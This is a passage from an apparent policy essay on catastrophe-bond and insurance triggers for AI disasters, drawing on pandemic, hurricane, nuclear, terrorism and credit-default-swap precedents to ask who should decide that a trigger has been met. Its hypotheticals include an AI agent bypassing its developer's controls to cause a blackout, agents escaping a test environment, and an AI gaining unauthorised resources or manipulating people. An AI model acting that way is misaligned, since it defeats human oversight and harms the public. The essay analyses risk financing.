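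Another option is to leave AI out of the trigger and accept that the bond will also pay for blackouts caused by ice storms. Cyber policies similarly tend to cover ransomware and data breaches whether or not AI helped the attacker, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). A blackout bond of this kind would suit a government or grid operator, which suffers from a blackout whatever its cause, better than a developer, which would be buying cover for storms that cost it nothing.

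**An index trigger** pays when total losses across an industry pass a stated sum. A data company adds up insurers' claims figures and publishes an estimate, which it may revise for months. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages* reports that one such company, PCS, classed two cloud outages in October 2025 as small cyber catastrophes. If the developer's bond paid once insured losses from AI reached $10 billion in a year, the blackout's $8 billion would not be enough, but another $2 billion of losses from rivals' models would make the bond pay.

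No single company can easily move an industry-wide loss total. But a developer might collect after its rivals' failures and not after its own, and someone still has to decide which losses count as AI losses. As more insurers exclude AI losses from their policies, an index of insured losses also falls even if the harm stays the same.

**A hybrid trigger** combines two or more of these triggers. The bond might pay $100 million when the outage figure passes its threshold, and up to $400 million more once a court finds the developer liable. The first payment would arrive in weeks, but it might be for an outage caused by an ice storm rather than by AI. The rest would have to wait for the court's decision. Madhav and colleagues note that hybrids are less common because they are complicated.

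| Trigger | When the blackout money arrives | Likeliest error | Who could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | After years of litigation | Victims lose on causation | Developer, through settlements |
| Parametric | Within weeks | Pays for an ice storm, or misses a shorter attack | Grid operator |
| Index | After months of estimates, if at all | Depends on other companies' losses | Whoever classifies losses as AI losses |
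| Hybrid | Part in weeks, the rest in years | A mixture of the above | Both developer and grid operator |

Investors in cyber risk have mostly accepted indemnity triggers, the slow option. In a list of deals compiled by the Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, the cyber bonds that Beazley, AXIS and Chubb sponsored in 2023 all had indemnity triggers. Swiss Re used an industry index, and in 2024 Hannover Re sponsored a parametric bond tied to cloud outages. Insurers can use indemnity triggers more easily than AI developers can, because insurers' losses are claims they have already paid, while developers' losses are damages they are still fighting in court.

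### Measuring basis risk

Basis risk is the chance that the trigger and the loss do not match. Its two parts are the share of catastrophes that go unpaid and the rate of false payouts. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a bond's trigger catches 70% of catastrophes and fires falsely in 0.5% of other years. In 10,000 years there would be 100 catastrophes. The bond would pay for 70 of them, and would also pay in about 50 of the 9,900 other years. So only 59% of payouts would follow a catastrophe, and 30% of catastrophes would go unpaid.

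In general, if p is the yearly chance of a catastrophe, s the share that the trigger catches and f the rate of false payouts in other years, the share of payouts that follow a real catastrophe is:

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

A drafter can reduce one error by accepting more of the other:

| Trigger | Catastrophes paid | False payouts, per year without a catastrophe | Payouts that follow a catastrophe |
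|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0.1% | 83% |
| Middle | 70% | 0.5% | 59% |
| Loose | 90% | 2% | 31% |

The best trigger depends on who is choosing. Victims would prefer the loose trigger at the same price, but it would be more expensive because investors will charge for all expected payouts, including false alarms. With the middle trigger, a $500 million bond pays out an average of about $6 million a year, of which $2.5 million goes on false alarms. With the loose trigger, the average is $14.4 million, of which $9.9 million goes on false alarms.

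When catastrophes are rarer, a larger share of payouts are false alarms. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% instead of 1%, only 12% of the middle trigger's payouts follow a real catastrophe, even though the trigger is just as accurate. The worst AI disasters are presumably the rarest, so a trigger written for them needs an extremely low rate of false alarms.

Nobody knows these rates for AI. The designer of a storm bond can test a draft trigger against decades of recorded storms and see which ones would have triggered a payout. Madhav and colleagues recommend doing this, adding simulated events where the record is thin, and listing in advance the events that should not trigger a payout. AI has almost no record to test against, so the test would rest on invented scenarios. Madhav and colleagues also warn against designing a trigger around the most recent event. A trigger designed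 that way in late 2026 would cover agents escaping a test environment but not a poisoned water supply.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank sold the first pandemic bonds in 2017, after donors had been slow to pay for the response to Ebola in West Africa. Together with swaps, contracts with reinsurers that paid on the same terms, the bonds offered up to $425 million to the world's poorest countries. Donor governments paid the premiums. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus, all of which had to hold at once:

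- at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in developing countries;
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began;
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases;
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries;
- exponential growth in cases in developing countries, as calculated by the modelling company AIR Worldwide.

The first test of the pandemic bonds was an Ebola outbreak that began in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. Confirmed deaths soon passed the threshold of 250, and investors would have lost $28.5 million at that point if the disease had also spread across a border, according to Artemis' *Ebola deaths pass pandemic cat bond trigger*. The toll had reached 2,169 when GlobalCapital published *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*, but the bonds had still paid nothing because the outbreak had not killed enough people in any other country.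 A separate pool of donors' cash, which a committee could release even if the bonds' conditions were not met, provided $50 million.

Michael Bennett, a World Bank official, told Karin Strohecker of Reuters that the bonds covered only cross-border outbreaks. Madhav and colleagues agree that the trigger worked as designed and that critics should have criticized the definition of the event. I find this only half convincing. It shows that the people who did the calculation made no mistake, but a drafter can make any trigger look accurate by defining the event as whatever the trigger detects. It is more useful to compare the trigger with the loss the buyer wanted to cover, and whether an outbreak crosses a border has little to do with how many people it kills.

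COVID-19 met the conditions, but slowly. The World Health Organization called it a pandemic on 11 March 2020. In April, AIR initially reported that cases were not growing fast enough. Professional investors had disagreed beforehand about whether they would be, with one asset manager's calculations pointing to a payout and another's not, according to Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic*. AIR's next report found that all the conditions had been met, and the World Bank's bonds and swaps were triggered on 17 April. They paid out $195.84 million: all $150 million in the riskier class and a sixth of the $275 million in the safer class. By the end of September the money had reached 64 countries, an average of $3 million each.

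Even Dirk Schmelzer, whose firm had invested in the bonds, acknowledged that they had failed to provide fast funding. The twelve-week wait had made that almost certain. The World Bank can fairly point out that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the bonds triggered, so by that measure the money came early. But reported cases are a poor guide to infections where there are few tests, and many poor countries struggled to get enough tests to prove they had cases at all, according to ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million*. The World Bank let the cover lapse in July 2020.

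AI triggers could easily repeat two of these faults. First, the growth condition was so complicated, and its method so hard to obtain, that outsiders could not readily check it. Second, requiring confirmed cases favours those best able to confirm them. A trigger that counted confirmed AI failures would similarly favour companies with good logs over a small hospital that kept none.

### Jamaica's storm bonds

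In 2024 the government of Jamaica bought $150 million of hurricane cover through a World Bank bond. The contract divides the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with a threshold for the air pressure at a storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms. If the centre crosses a box with its pressure at or below that box's threshold, the bond pays at least 30% of the principal, and 100% for the strongest storms.

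Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica that July and did about $200 million of damage. Its central pressure was 959 millibars at the closest point, according to Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*. The bond paid nothing because the two boxes Beryl crossed had thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars, which required a stronger storm. Beryl was strong enough for the next box, which had a threshold of 960, but narrowly missed it. Meenan calculates in *Hurricane Beryl* that Jamaica would have received at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 kilometres further north.

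Critics called this a failure. Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) cites a report arguing that the rigid conditions protect investors and leave Jamaica exposed, and adds that damaging storms in 2021 and 2022 had not triggered an earlier bond either. Meenan replies that Beryl was not an example of basis risk. The 2024 bond was meant for storms that come about once in 42 years, but Beryl was roughly the fifth most damaging storm in 25 years relative to the size of the economy. He adds that Jamaica's other disaster funds were enough to cover the government's costs.

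The point about frequency answers most of the criticism. The other funds show that Jamaica had planned well, not that the trigger was accurate. Neither point justifies a jump from nothing to $45 million over 15 kilometres. A smaller minimum payment would have reduced that jump.

Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica directly in October 2025. *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* (You) reports that nine days after landfall, AIR used pressure and position data from the US National Hurricane Center to confirm that the bond owed the full $150 million, and that Jamaica had the money by December. The payout was fast partly because the bond used readings that were available almost at once. Some older bonds relied on a reanalysed storm track that could take weeks to appear and might then change. The payout was still small compared with the damage, which the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank put at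 $8.8 billion.

Jamaica then bought $200 million of new cover with a looser trigger. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) puts the yearly chance of some payout at 3.86%, compared with 2.34% for the 2024 bond. Twenty-five investors took part, up from 15, even though the previous group had just lost their entire investment. This suggests that investors will accept losses from a trigger they understood when they bought the bond.

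### Cloud outages and AI performance cover

Cumulus Re is the closest software equivalent to a hurricane bond. It protects the reinsurer Hannover Re against long cloud outages, paying if Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud service stays down for long enough in one of the listed American or European regions. The third version, issued in April 2026, holds $35 million, up from $20 million the year before, according to Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026). Parametrix, which monitors the outages, says the bond did not trigger in its first two years.

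Hannover Re's cloud bond came fairly close to paying in October 2025, when a fault at Amazon disrupted more than 70,000 organisations. The cyber loss modeller CyberCube put the insured cost at between $38 million and $581 million. Reinsurance News quotes CyberCube's estimate that the disruption lasted 15 to 16 hours, longer than the 8 to 12 hours after which most cyber policies start to pay. According to Artemis, the cloud bonds issued up to then required more than 24 hours. Insurers could therefore face claims from the outage while the bond paid nothing. Hannover Re probably wanted this, since it bought the bond for much larger events.

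Even an outage can be tricky to measure. The Casualty Actuarial Society says this one lasted up to 12 hours. Both figures may be right, because services recover at different times and customers take even longer. But with a 14-hour threshold, the payout would have depended on which service the contract required Parametrix to monitor.

The same design could cover an outage at a frontier developer. Its customers or their insurers would have to hold the cover, because the developer could trigger a payout by switching off its own service.

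Munich Re's aiSure, its policy for errors by AI models, uses a measurement closer to what models do. The part that covers a business's own losses has what *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) calls a "parametric-like trigger". An AI failure that causes a financial loss is enough to trigger a payout, without a lawsuit. Munich Re's experts examine the model first and use its error rate to set the price. Suppose a vendor promises a bank that its fraud detector will miss no more than 5% of fraudulent payments. If the detector misses 8% over a quarter, such a policy could pay for the shortfall. The bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, so both sides can count the misses.

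A performance guarantee works for a narrow task that a model repeats thousands of times with a checkable answer, but it doesn't extend to catastrophes. If a model handles 100 million requests safely and helps with one attack on a power grid that kills 90 people, its error rate is one in 100 million, which wouldn't breach any sensible guarantee.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI developers

The most detailed plan for applying these tools to frontier developers is *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by Reti and Weil, the law professor who would make developers pay punitive damages for uninsurable risks. It proposes that developers sponsor catastrophe bonds, which would cost them less as independent ratings of their safety improve. It estimates that five large developers could initially support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The higher figure is a third of what Anthropic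 paid to settle one copyright case.

Reti and Weil consider three triggers. Damages awarded by a court would be accurate but slow. A measurable event would be faster, and they give the example of an AI system autonomously gaining access to resources above a certain threshold. They acknowledge that it is difficult to find events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. An index of AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which company was responsible, but it would weaken each company's reason to be careful, because all of them would share the cost of one developer's failure.

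They think combining a technical trigger with a court ruling may be the most practical option. When a specified technical failure occurred, the bond's money would move into escrow, where neither side could take it. Victims would receive it only after a court confirmed that the developer was liable.

In the blackout example, investigators might find within a month that the agent had bypassed its developer's controls. The $500 million would go into escrow in February, but the victims would still wait years for the court. Escrow wouldn't make the money much safer, because a catastrophe bond already keeps its cash in a trust. But it would stop the money from going back to investors if the bond matured before the lawsuit ended, which matters a great deal when the bond lasts three years and the lawsuit takes six.

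Requiring both conditions also reduces false payouts but misses more catastrophes. Suppose the technical condition catches 70% of catastrophes and is falsely met in 0.5% of other years, like the middle trigger above. A court then finds the developer liable in 80% of those catastrophes and 5% of the false alarms. About 96% of payouts would follow a real catastrophe, up from 59%, but the bond would pay for only 56% of catastrophes, down from 70%. Investors' money would also be frozen after every false alarm, so the contract would need a date for returning it if nobody sued. Releasing perhaps a fifth of the money as soon as the technical failure was confirmed would help victims sooner, but would also lead to some false payouts.

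Reporting the technical failure would secure money for the developer to pay the damages it owes, but would also give the victims' lawyers their best evidence.

A reader commenting on AI Frontiers called the article "hand wavy on the trigger conditions" and suspected that these were the hard part. The reader asked what it means for an AI system to control resources if the money is in the name of a person who does whatever the system tells them to. The reader also raised cases in which an AI system tricks someone into helping it, several developers' models work together, or a person sets off a biological weapon obtained with AI. The reader pointed out that court awards and industry indexes don't avoid the problem, because someone must still define which lawsuits and which losses count.

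The objection is right about the resources trigger. A low threshold might have caught the Hugging Face breach, in which nobody was hurt. No threshold would have caught the Binance theft, because thieves, not an AI system, controlled the $6.3 billion. Agents that manage large budgets with their owners' permission could set off the trigger every day unless the contract also required the access to be unauthorised. It is easier to judge whether access to a computer account is unauthorised than whether an AI system's influence over a person is. A drafter could reasonably limit the trigger to unauthorised access to computers and accept that the bond won't cover cases where an AI system manipulates people.

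Courts, measurements and industry would survive a $12 billion blackout and most of the other disasters that a $500 million bond could help with. Another commenter argued that the catastrophes that matter most would leave none of these behind, and no bond would help if that happened.

### Triggers that developers write themselves

A group of academics took the opposite approach in 2026. Their "AI risk bonds" have no standard triggers, because the academics think that nobody can list in advance how AI systems will misbehave and that any fixed list would soon be out of date. Each developer would write its own trigger before selling the bond. Auditors would assess the wording. If it was too lenient, narrow or vague, investors would demand a higher return or refuse to buy.

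This is probably true of vague triggers, since investors dislike losing money to an event they didn't foresee, but it is wrong about narrow ones. Investors lose their principal when the trigger is met, so a narrower trigger is better for them. The academics' own model of the bond's yield also implies that a trigger that is harder to meet lowers the return investors require.

Suppose a developer sells a three-year bond that pays if a single model, acting without any human instruction, kills at least 50 people within 24 hours, and a court enters final judgment against the developer before the bond matures. If each of these four reasonable-sounding conditions were met in half of all catastrophes, independently of the others, the bond would pay for one catastrophe in 16. In practice, the deadline for the judgment would by itself exclude nearly all catastrophes, including the blackout.

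Specialist investment funds could probably detect that this trigger was written never to fire, since they employ lawyers and modellers to estimate their risk of loss. But they would have no reason to complain. They would expect to lose $10 million a year on a $500 million bond with a real 2% yearly chance of a full payout, and almost nothing on this one, so they would compete to buy it at a lower return. A poor rating from an auditor wouldn't deter them if it was given because the bond would never pay out.

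The low return would be visible to everyone else but hard to interpret. If a careful developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and its bond pays out for every catastrophe, while a reckless developer has a 2% chance and its bond pays out for only one in 20, investors in either bond face a 0.1% yearly chance of loss. Both bonds would offer about the same return, and the reckless developer could present its low return as proof of safety.

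A developer that wants cover has no reason to choose a trigger that will never be met, but one that is forced to buy a bond might. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators might require minimum cover as a condition of a licence, and the cheapest way to comply would be a bond that never pays. A regulator could guard against this by publishing a set of scenarios, such as the blackout and the water poisoning, and requiring each developer to state which ones its bond would pay for and when. Jamaica's bond already allows this kind of check. Its grid and thresholds were clear enough that, while Beryl was still moving away from the island, outsiders could work out that investors would probably keep their money.

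## Who decides that a trigger has been met

The trigger in Jamaica's bond left almost nothing to judgment. A trigger that mentions an AI system requires far more judgment, so its drafters must also choose a determination body, meaning the person, agency, committee or court with authority to declare that an event qualifies. If they don't choose one, the decision falls to the courts, which are slow. Other fields have given the job to a regulator, a minister, a committee of traders or a panel of experts, and their records show that the outcome depends heavily on who applies the trigger's wording.

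### A regulator with numerical criteria

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs liability for American nuclear accidents and provides three layers of cover. The operator of each large reactor site buys $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments, which adds almost $16 billion. This second layer is residual liability in practice, since owners of safe reactors pay for someone else's accident. If both layers run out, Congress has promised only to consider further compensation.

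None of this money depends on a special finding. The Act has a separate trigger for its stricter liability rule, an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, decides whether one has taken place. As the NRC explained in a notice of October 2000, the Act itself requires both a substantial release of radiation and substantial damage outside the site. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences* turns these into numbers:

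- **Release:** someone offsite received, or might receive, a dose above 20 rem to the whole body or bone marrow, 30 rem to the thyroid or another organ, or 60 rem to the skin. Alternatively, at least 100 square metres of offsite property is contaminated above listed levels, such as 4 millirads an hour of beta or gamma radiation. (Twenty rem is roughly the dose from twenty CT scans of the abdomen.)
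- **Damage:** within 30 days, at least five people offsite die or go to hospital with clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material. Alternatively, one person loses $2.5 million, everyone together loses $5 million, or at least 50 people lose $5,000 each and the total reaches $1 million.

After a finding, victims must still sue or settle to be paid, and the defendant can still dispute their injuries, the cause and the amount. But the operator and its insurers give up other defences, including that the operator took reasonable care or that the victim was partly at fault.

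The most important test was Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979 and more than 100,000 people left the area. In April 1980, the NRC decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The highest dose anyone offsite could have received was below 0.1 rem, less than 0.5% of the whole-body threshold.

Insurers paid anyway, giving evacuated families money for living costs within days and later funding a settlement of $20 million for economic losses and $5 million for a public health fund. Claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million. Some 2,000 people also sued over illnesses they blamed on the radiation, but a federal judge ruled against them in 1996 because they lacked adequate evidence of high doses. They would have needed that evidence even with a finding by the NRC.

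The regulations set the release levels so low that substantial damage was supposed to be "extremely unlikely" if a release stayed below them. Three Mile Island casts doubt on that, because the settlement for economic losses was four times the $5 million threshold. The regulations count the cost of appropriate protective action as damage, though lawyers could argue about how much of the settlement qualified. An AI accident could produce the same mismatch between losses and the trigger. If hospitals disconnected a widely used model because they feared it was compromised, they could lose billions of dollars even if an investigation later found no attack.

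The NRC has the expertise to judge radiation without relying on the operator's word. It has less of a conflict of interest than an insurer, though a finding might suggest that it had licensed an unsafe plant. Anyone affected, the operator and the operator's insurers can all ask for a ruling. If the NRC lacks enough information after seven days, it publishes a request for evidence. If it makes no finding within 90 days of that notice, the answer is automatically no unless it extends the deadline. The decision on Three Mile Island took more than a year. The Act bars courts from reviewing the NRC's decision.

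Numerical criteria also become outdated. The damage figures date from 1968, and prices have since risen about ninefold, so a much smaller accident now meets them.

### A minister with discretion

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the US federal government shares insurers' losses from acts that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism. The secretary must consult the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security, and can't delegate the decision. Congress passed the act after insurers responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by excluding terrorism from their policies. Trout and colleagues write that the loss of cover halted construction and grounded aviation.

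To qualify, an act must be violent or dangerous to people, property or infrastructure. It must generally cause damage in the United States, and one or more individuals must have committed it to coerce the public or the government. The secretary can't certify an act that causes $5 million or less of property and casualty insurance losses. The government pays nothing until certified acts have caused more than $200 million of insured losses in a calendar year. Each insurer then bears losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines, and the government pays 80% of the rest, subject to a yearly limit of $100 billion on the whole programme. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $700 million of losses would bear the first $200 million and recover $400 million of the remaining $500 million.

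Certification matters even when it leads to no federal payment. Many businesses decline terrorism cover, and their policies often exclude only certified acts. If an attack causes $10 million of losses, certifying it would cost the Treasury nothing but could leave those businesses unpaid. A business that bought cover only for certified acts could be paid only if the attack were certified.

No Treasury secretary has ever certified an act of terrorism under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 killed three people and injured more than 260, and prosecutors charged the surviving bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction. But most of the insured cost was medical treatment, and the Act doesn't cover health insurance. The losses it does cover probably stayed below the $5 million threshold for certification, in which case the secretary had no power to certify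 the attack, even though it was clearly terrorism.

The episode is therefore better evidence of how long ministers can leave people waiting than of whether they refuse to certify clear cases. Businesses and insurers complained of the uncertainty, and in 2015 Congress told the Treasury to study a timetable. The resulting rules provide for public notices while the secretary considers whether to certify an act, but set no deadline for the decision. Courts can't review the decision, whichever way it goes. The secretary has access to police and intelligence findings, but is also responsible for the budget that payments would come from and belongs to an administration that may not want to call an attack terrorism.

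The definition would also treat AI disasters differently even if insurers' losses were the same. If a militant had directed the AI agent in the blackout example in order to coerce the government, the secretary could certify the attack. If the agent had acted on its own, the secretary probably could not, because no individual would have committed the act for that purpose.

### A committee of market participants

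A credit default swap works much like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if there is a "credit event", such as a missed interest payment. Buyers and sellers once had to agree among themselves whether a credit event had happened, but since 2009 determinations committees have decided for the whole market. IFR's *Regulators keen to make CDS panel 'completely independent'* (2025) puts the size of that market at $9 trillion.

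Each of the five regional committees has up to ten voting banks that deal in the swaps and five voting investment firms, according to the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees. Trading volume determines which banks join, and a random draw helps select the investment firms. These firms understand the contracts well, partly because they often own them. IFR reports that a firm may gain or lose money from its vote.

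The rules are meant to limit this conflict. Firms must send lawyers, not traders, and a decision needs 80% of the vote. On a full committee that is 12 of 15 votes, so any four firms can block a decision and send the question to outside reviewers. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *External Review Panel List* (2025) names six people for the Americas and four senior barristers for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The review acts as an appeal before the decision takes effect, and it is far quicker than a lawsuit.

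The committees' hardest problem came from a default that a company planned. GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, owned $333 million of protection against a default by Hovnanian, an American housebuilder. In December 2017 GSO agreed to finance Hovnanian on favourable terms. Under the deal, a subsidiary of Hovnanian would buy $26 million of Hovnanian's 8% bonds, and Hovnanian would then miss the interest payment due to that subsidiary on 1 May 2018. The payment was half a year's interest, about $1 million, which Hovnanian in effect owed to itself. Hovnanian had enough money to pay it and would pay every other holder of the bonds, according to the court's opinion in *Solus Alternative Asset Management LP v. GSO Capital Partners L.P. et al* (2018).

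The deal would also have made the payout larger. A credit default swap pays

N × (1 − R)

where N is the amount of debt it protects and R is the price, as a fraction of face value, that the company's cheapest eligible bond fetches at auction. K&L Gates' *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018) explains that Hovnanian's other bonds traded at or above face value, so a default would have paid GSO little or nothing. But the deal created new 22-year bonds with a low interest rate, which some observers expected to trade at half their face value. With R at 0.5, GSO would have collected about $167 million because of a $1 million payment that Hovnanian could easily afford.

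Solus, a fund that had sold protection on Hovnanian, sued. The court declined to block the financing, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports, so the matter was headed for the committee. But the committee had no power to consider anyone's intentions or good faith, according to the board of ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade body. IFR described the committee as ill-equipped to judge motive.

The committee was also reluctant to rule early. In March 2018 someone submitted a question about the wording at issue, framed as hypothetical. An unsigned reply, *General Interest Question* (2018), objected that the committee would be deciding a live dispute without the facts of an actual default. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees (2018) closed the question two days after receiving it. According to K&L Gates, the committee also declined on 20 April to consider whether it had discretion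 to exclude a bond that would make the auction price artificially low.

Four days later, staff at the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, warned in their *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events* (2018) that such defaults might be market manipulation. Solus, GSO and Hovnanian settled on 30 May. Hovnanian paid the interest, and the committee never had to rule.

The industry then changed the trigger. Since January 2020, a company's missed payment has normally counted only if it results from, or leads to, a decline in the company's creditworthiness, according to Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020). A draft guidance note lists signs that a missed payment may not qualify, such as when it affects only the company's affiliates. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the new test might make rulings more subjective. That is a drawback, but the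 old trigger wasn't usefully objective, since one buyer could set it off for $1 million.

AI developers could deliberately cause triggers too, for example by switching off their own service if their bond paid for outages. A clause that excluded deliberate outages would prevent this, but it would also deny a payout to a developer that shut down a dangerous model. To distinguish the two cases, the determination body would have to decide whether the danger was genuine, so it would need staff who could understand the engineers' reasons and the power to examine the developer's motive.

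The committees are slowly becoming more independent. According to Mayer Brown's *Comprehensive Review Of The Functioning Of Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), a review that ISDA commissioned from the law firm Linklaters recommended that each committee have up to three independent members and publish its reasons for important decisions. Simon Firth, who led the review, told IFR that regulators would prefer completely independent committees, and he suggested retired commercial judges as members. Another lawyer replied that such judges are neither easy nor cheap to find.

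In July 2025 ISDA created a separate governance committee to oversee the process and change its rules (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, 2025). Ashurst notes that members of the governance committee can't also represent their firms on a determinations committee. But they still come mostly from firms in the market, and they can choose their successors by majority vote under the committee's charter (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, 2026). The governance committee is therefore more of a check on individual firms than on the industry.

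### An expert panel on artificial general intelligence

OpenAI and Microsoft once made billions of dollars depend on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. From 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights were to cover only technology that came before AGI. The six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when it had arrived, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI would therefore have decided whether its largest investor lost access to its best technology.

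OpenAI and Microsoft tried to make the definition of AGI more concrete in a 2023 agreement. It counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but deciding whether a system is able to generate them still requires a forecast.

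In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Before then, OpenAI alone could decide (Fortune, 2025). According to Microsoft (2025), if the panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. It would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whatever the panel decided.

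The panel could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but only OpenAI could start the process. It is hard to judge the panel beyond that because the announcement gave no definition of AGI, criteria, members, timetable or right of appeal. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the first three omissions. The people best able to assess a frontier model often work for a developer, used to work for one or own shares in one, so the announcement would also have needed to define "independent". Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* described a dispute as almost inevitable, given the secrecy and the sums involved.

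The companies avoided a ruling by removing the trigger. In February 2026 they still said that the definition and process were unchanged. Under the agreement Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison infers that the clause is dead, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that the panel no longer exists. The panel had existed on paper for six months and had issued no public ruling.

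Replacing the expert ruling with dates and a cap made sense for two companies dividing revenue, because both could plan around a date. Catastrophe cover can't substitute a fixed date for a ruling, because victims need the money when a disaster happens.

### Who could rule on an AI catastrophe

| Body | Technical knowledge | Main conflict of interest | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Strong | It licensed the plant | 90 days by default, but over a year for Three Mile Island | None |
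| Treasury secretary | Relies on other agencies | The government may have to pay | No deadline | None |
| Credit default swap committee | Strong | Members may hold the contracts | Much faster than a court | Outside review if a vote falls short of 80% |
| OpenAI–Microsoft panel | Members never announced | Unknown | No published timetable | None published |

Trout's proposed regime for "Critical AI Occurrences" borrows from nuclear law but doesn't specify who would decide whether one has occurred, as the NRC does for nuclear accidents. An AI regulator would find that decision harder than the NRC did at Three Mile Island. Anyone with the right instrument can measure radiation outside a nuclear plant, but most of the evidence about a model's behaviour stays on its developer's computers, as it did after the Hugging Face breach.

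Putting the developers on the committee, as the swaps market does with banks, would solve the problem of expertise but make the conflict of interest much worse. Banks can be on either side of a credit default swap, so a ruling can benefit some and hurt others, but under residual liability all the developers would be on the same side. If four rivals equally shared the $105 billion shortfall from the earlier example, each would save more than $26 billion if the committee ruled that the event didn't qualify. Requiring an 80% majority would not help if all of them wanted that ruling.

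A shared insurer would have a similar problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) recommends a specialised insurer for the largest developers' catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. The mutual could employ excellent investigators, but its owners would be paying one another's claims with their own money, so someone outside it should decide disputed cases.

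A minister would be a poor choice to decide whether a trigger has been met, because the government might have invested in the developer, relied on the model for defence or promised voters that the technology was safe. Ministers are better placed to decide whether to spend public money beyond the payout due under the contract, as Congress would after a very large nuclear accident.

The decision is probably best divided among several bodies. In the blackout example, the grid operator would report how many customers lost power, public authorities would count the dead, and a data company would estimate insured losses, none of which requires understanding AI. A technical panel would decide only whether the agent's actions met the contract's causal test, and a court would decide who was legally liable if the payout depended on that. The panel's question would then be narrow enough to answer in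 months, and its experts would not have to decide what counts as a catastrophe.

The parties should appoint the panel before any disaster, because afterward each side would look for experts who already agreed with it. Members should serve fixed terms, under published rules on shareholdings and past employment. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers approve specialist firms in advance to respond to AI incidents. Drafters could choose a panel in the same way, though not from the firms that had worked on the incident. Developers' engineers would have to explain their systems to the panel but would not vote.

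The number of members and the majority required also affect the result. If each of five experts has an 80% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, a simple majority is right 94% of the time. Requiring four votes out of five cuts the chance of a wrong ruling from about 6% to below 1%, but leaves about 26% of cases undecided. For a $500 million bond, that could be worthwhile if a second panel hears the undecided cases quickly. If all five experts rely on the same misleading account from the developer, however, their mistakes won't be independent, and adding members would help little. It would help more to give one member access to the original records.

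Access to the developer's records is the hardest part to arrange by contract. A developer that sponsors a bond can agree in advance to open its records to the panel. A hospital that buys insurance can't make that promise for the company whose model it uses, and neither can its insurer. Either the developer's terms of service must grant access, or a law must let a regulator demand the records and pass them to the panel under confidentiality rules. Under such a law, the regulator would obtain the records but wouldn't have to decide a case that might reflect badly on its own supervision.

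The contract also has to state what happens if the panel fails to decide. If the NRC misses its deadline, the trigger counts as not met, and the effect is the same if the Treasury secretary never decides. Both rules favour whoever would have had to pay. Automatic payment after a missed deadline would reward a sponsor for delaying the investigation. Sending an undecided case to outside reviewers, as the swaps committees do, favours neither side, provided that the reviewers also have a deadline and the bond's money stays in trust until they rule.

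## What makes an independent assessment of AI risk auditable

Insurers and bond investors have to judge a developer before any disaster, when they set the price, whereas a panel that rules on a trigger examines the developer afterward. Most insurers and investors can't inspect the developer's models, so they rely on an outside auditor to check its claims and report the results. They can lose money if the auditor is wrong, so they need a way to check the auditor's work.

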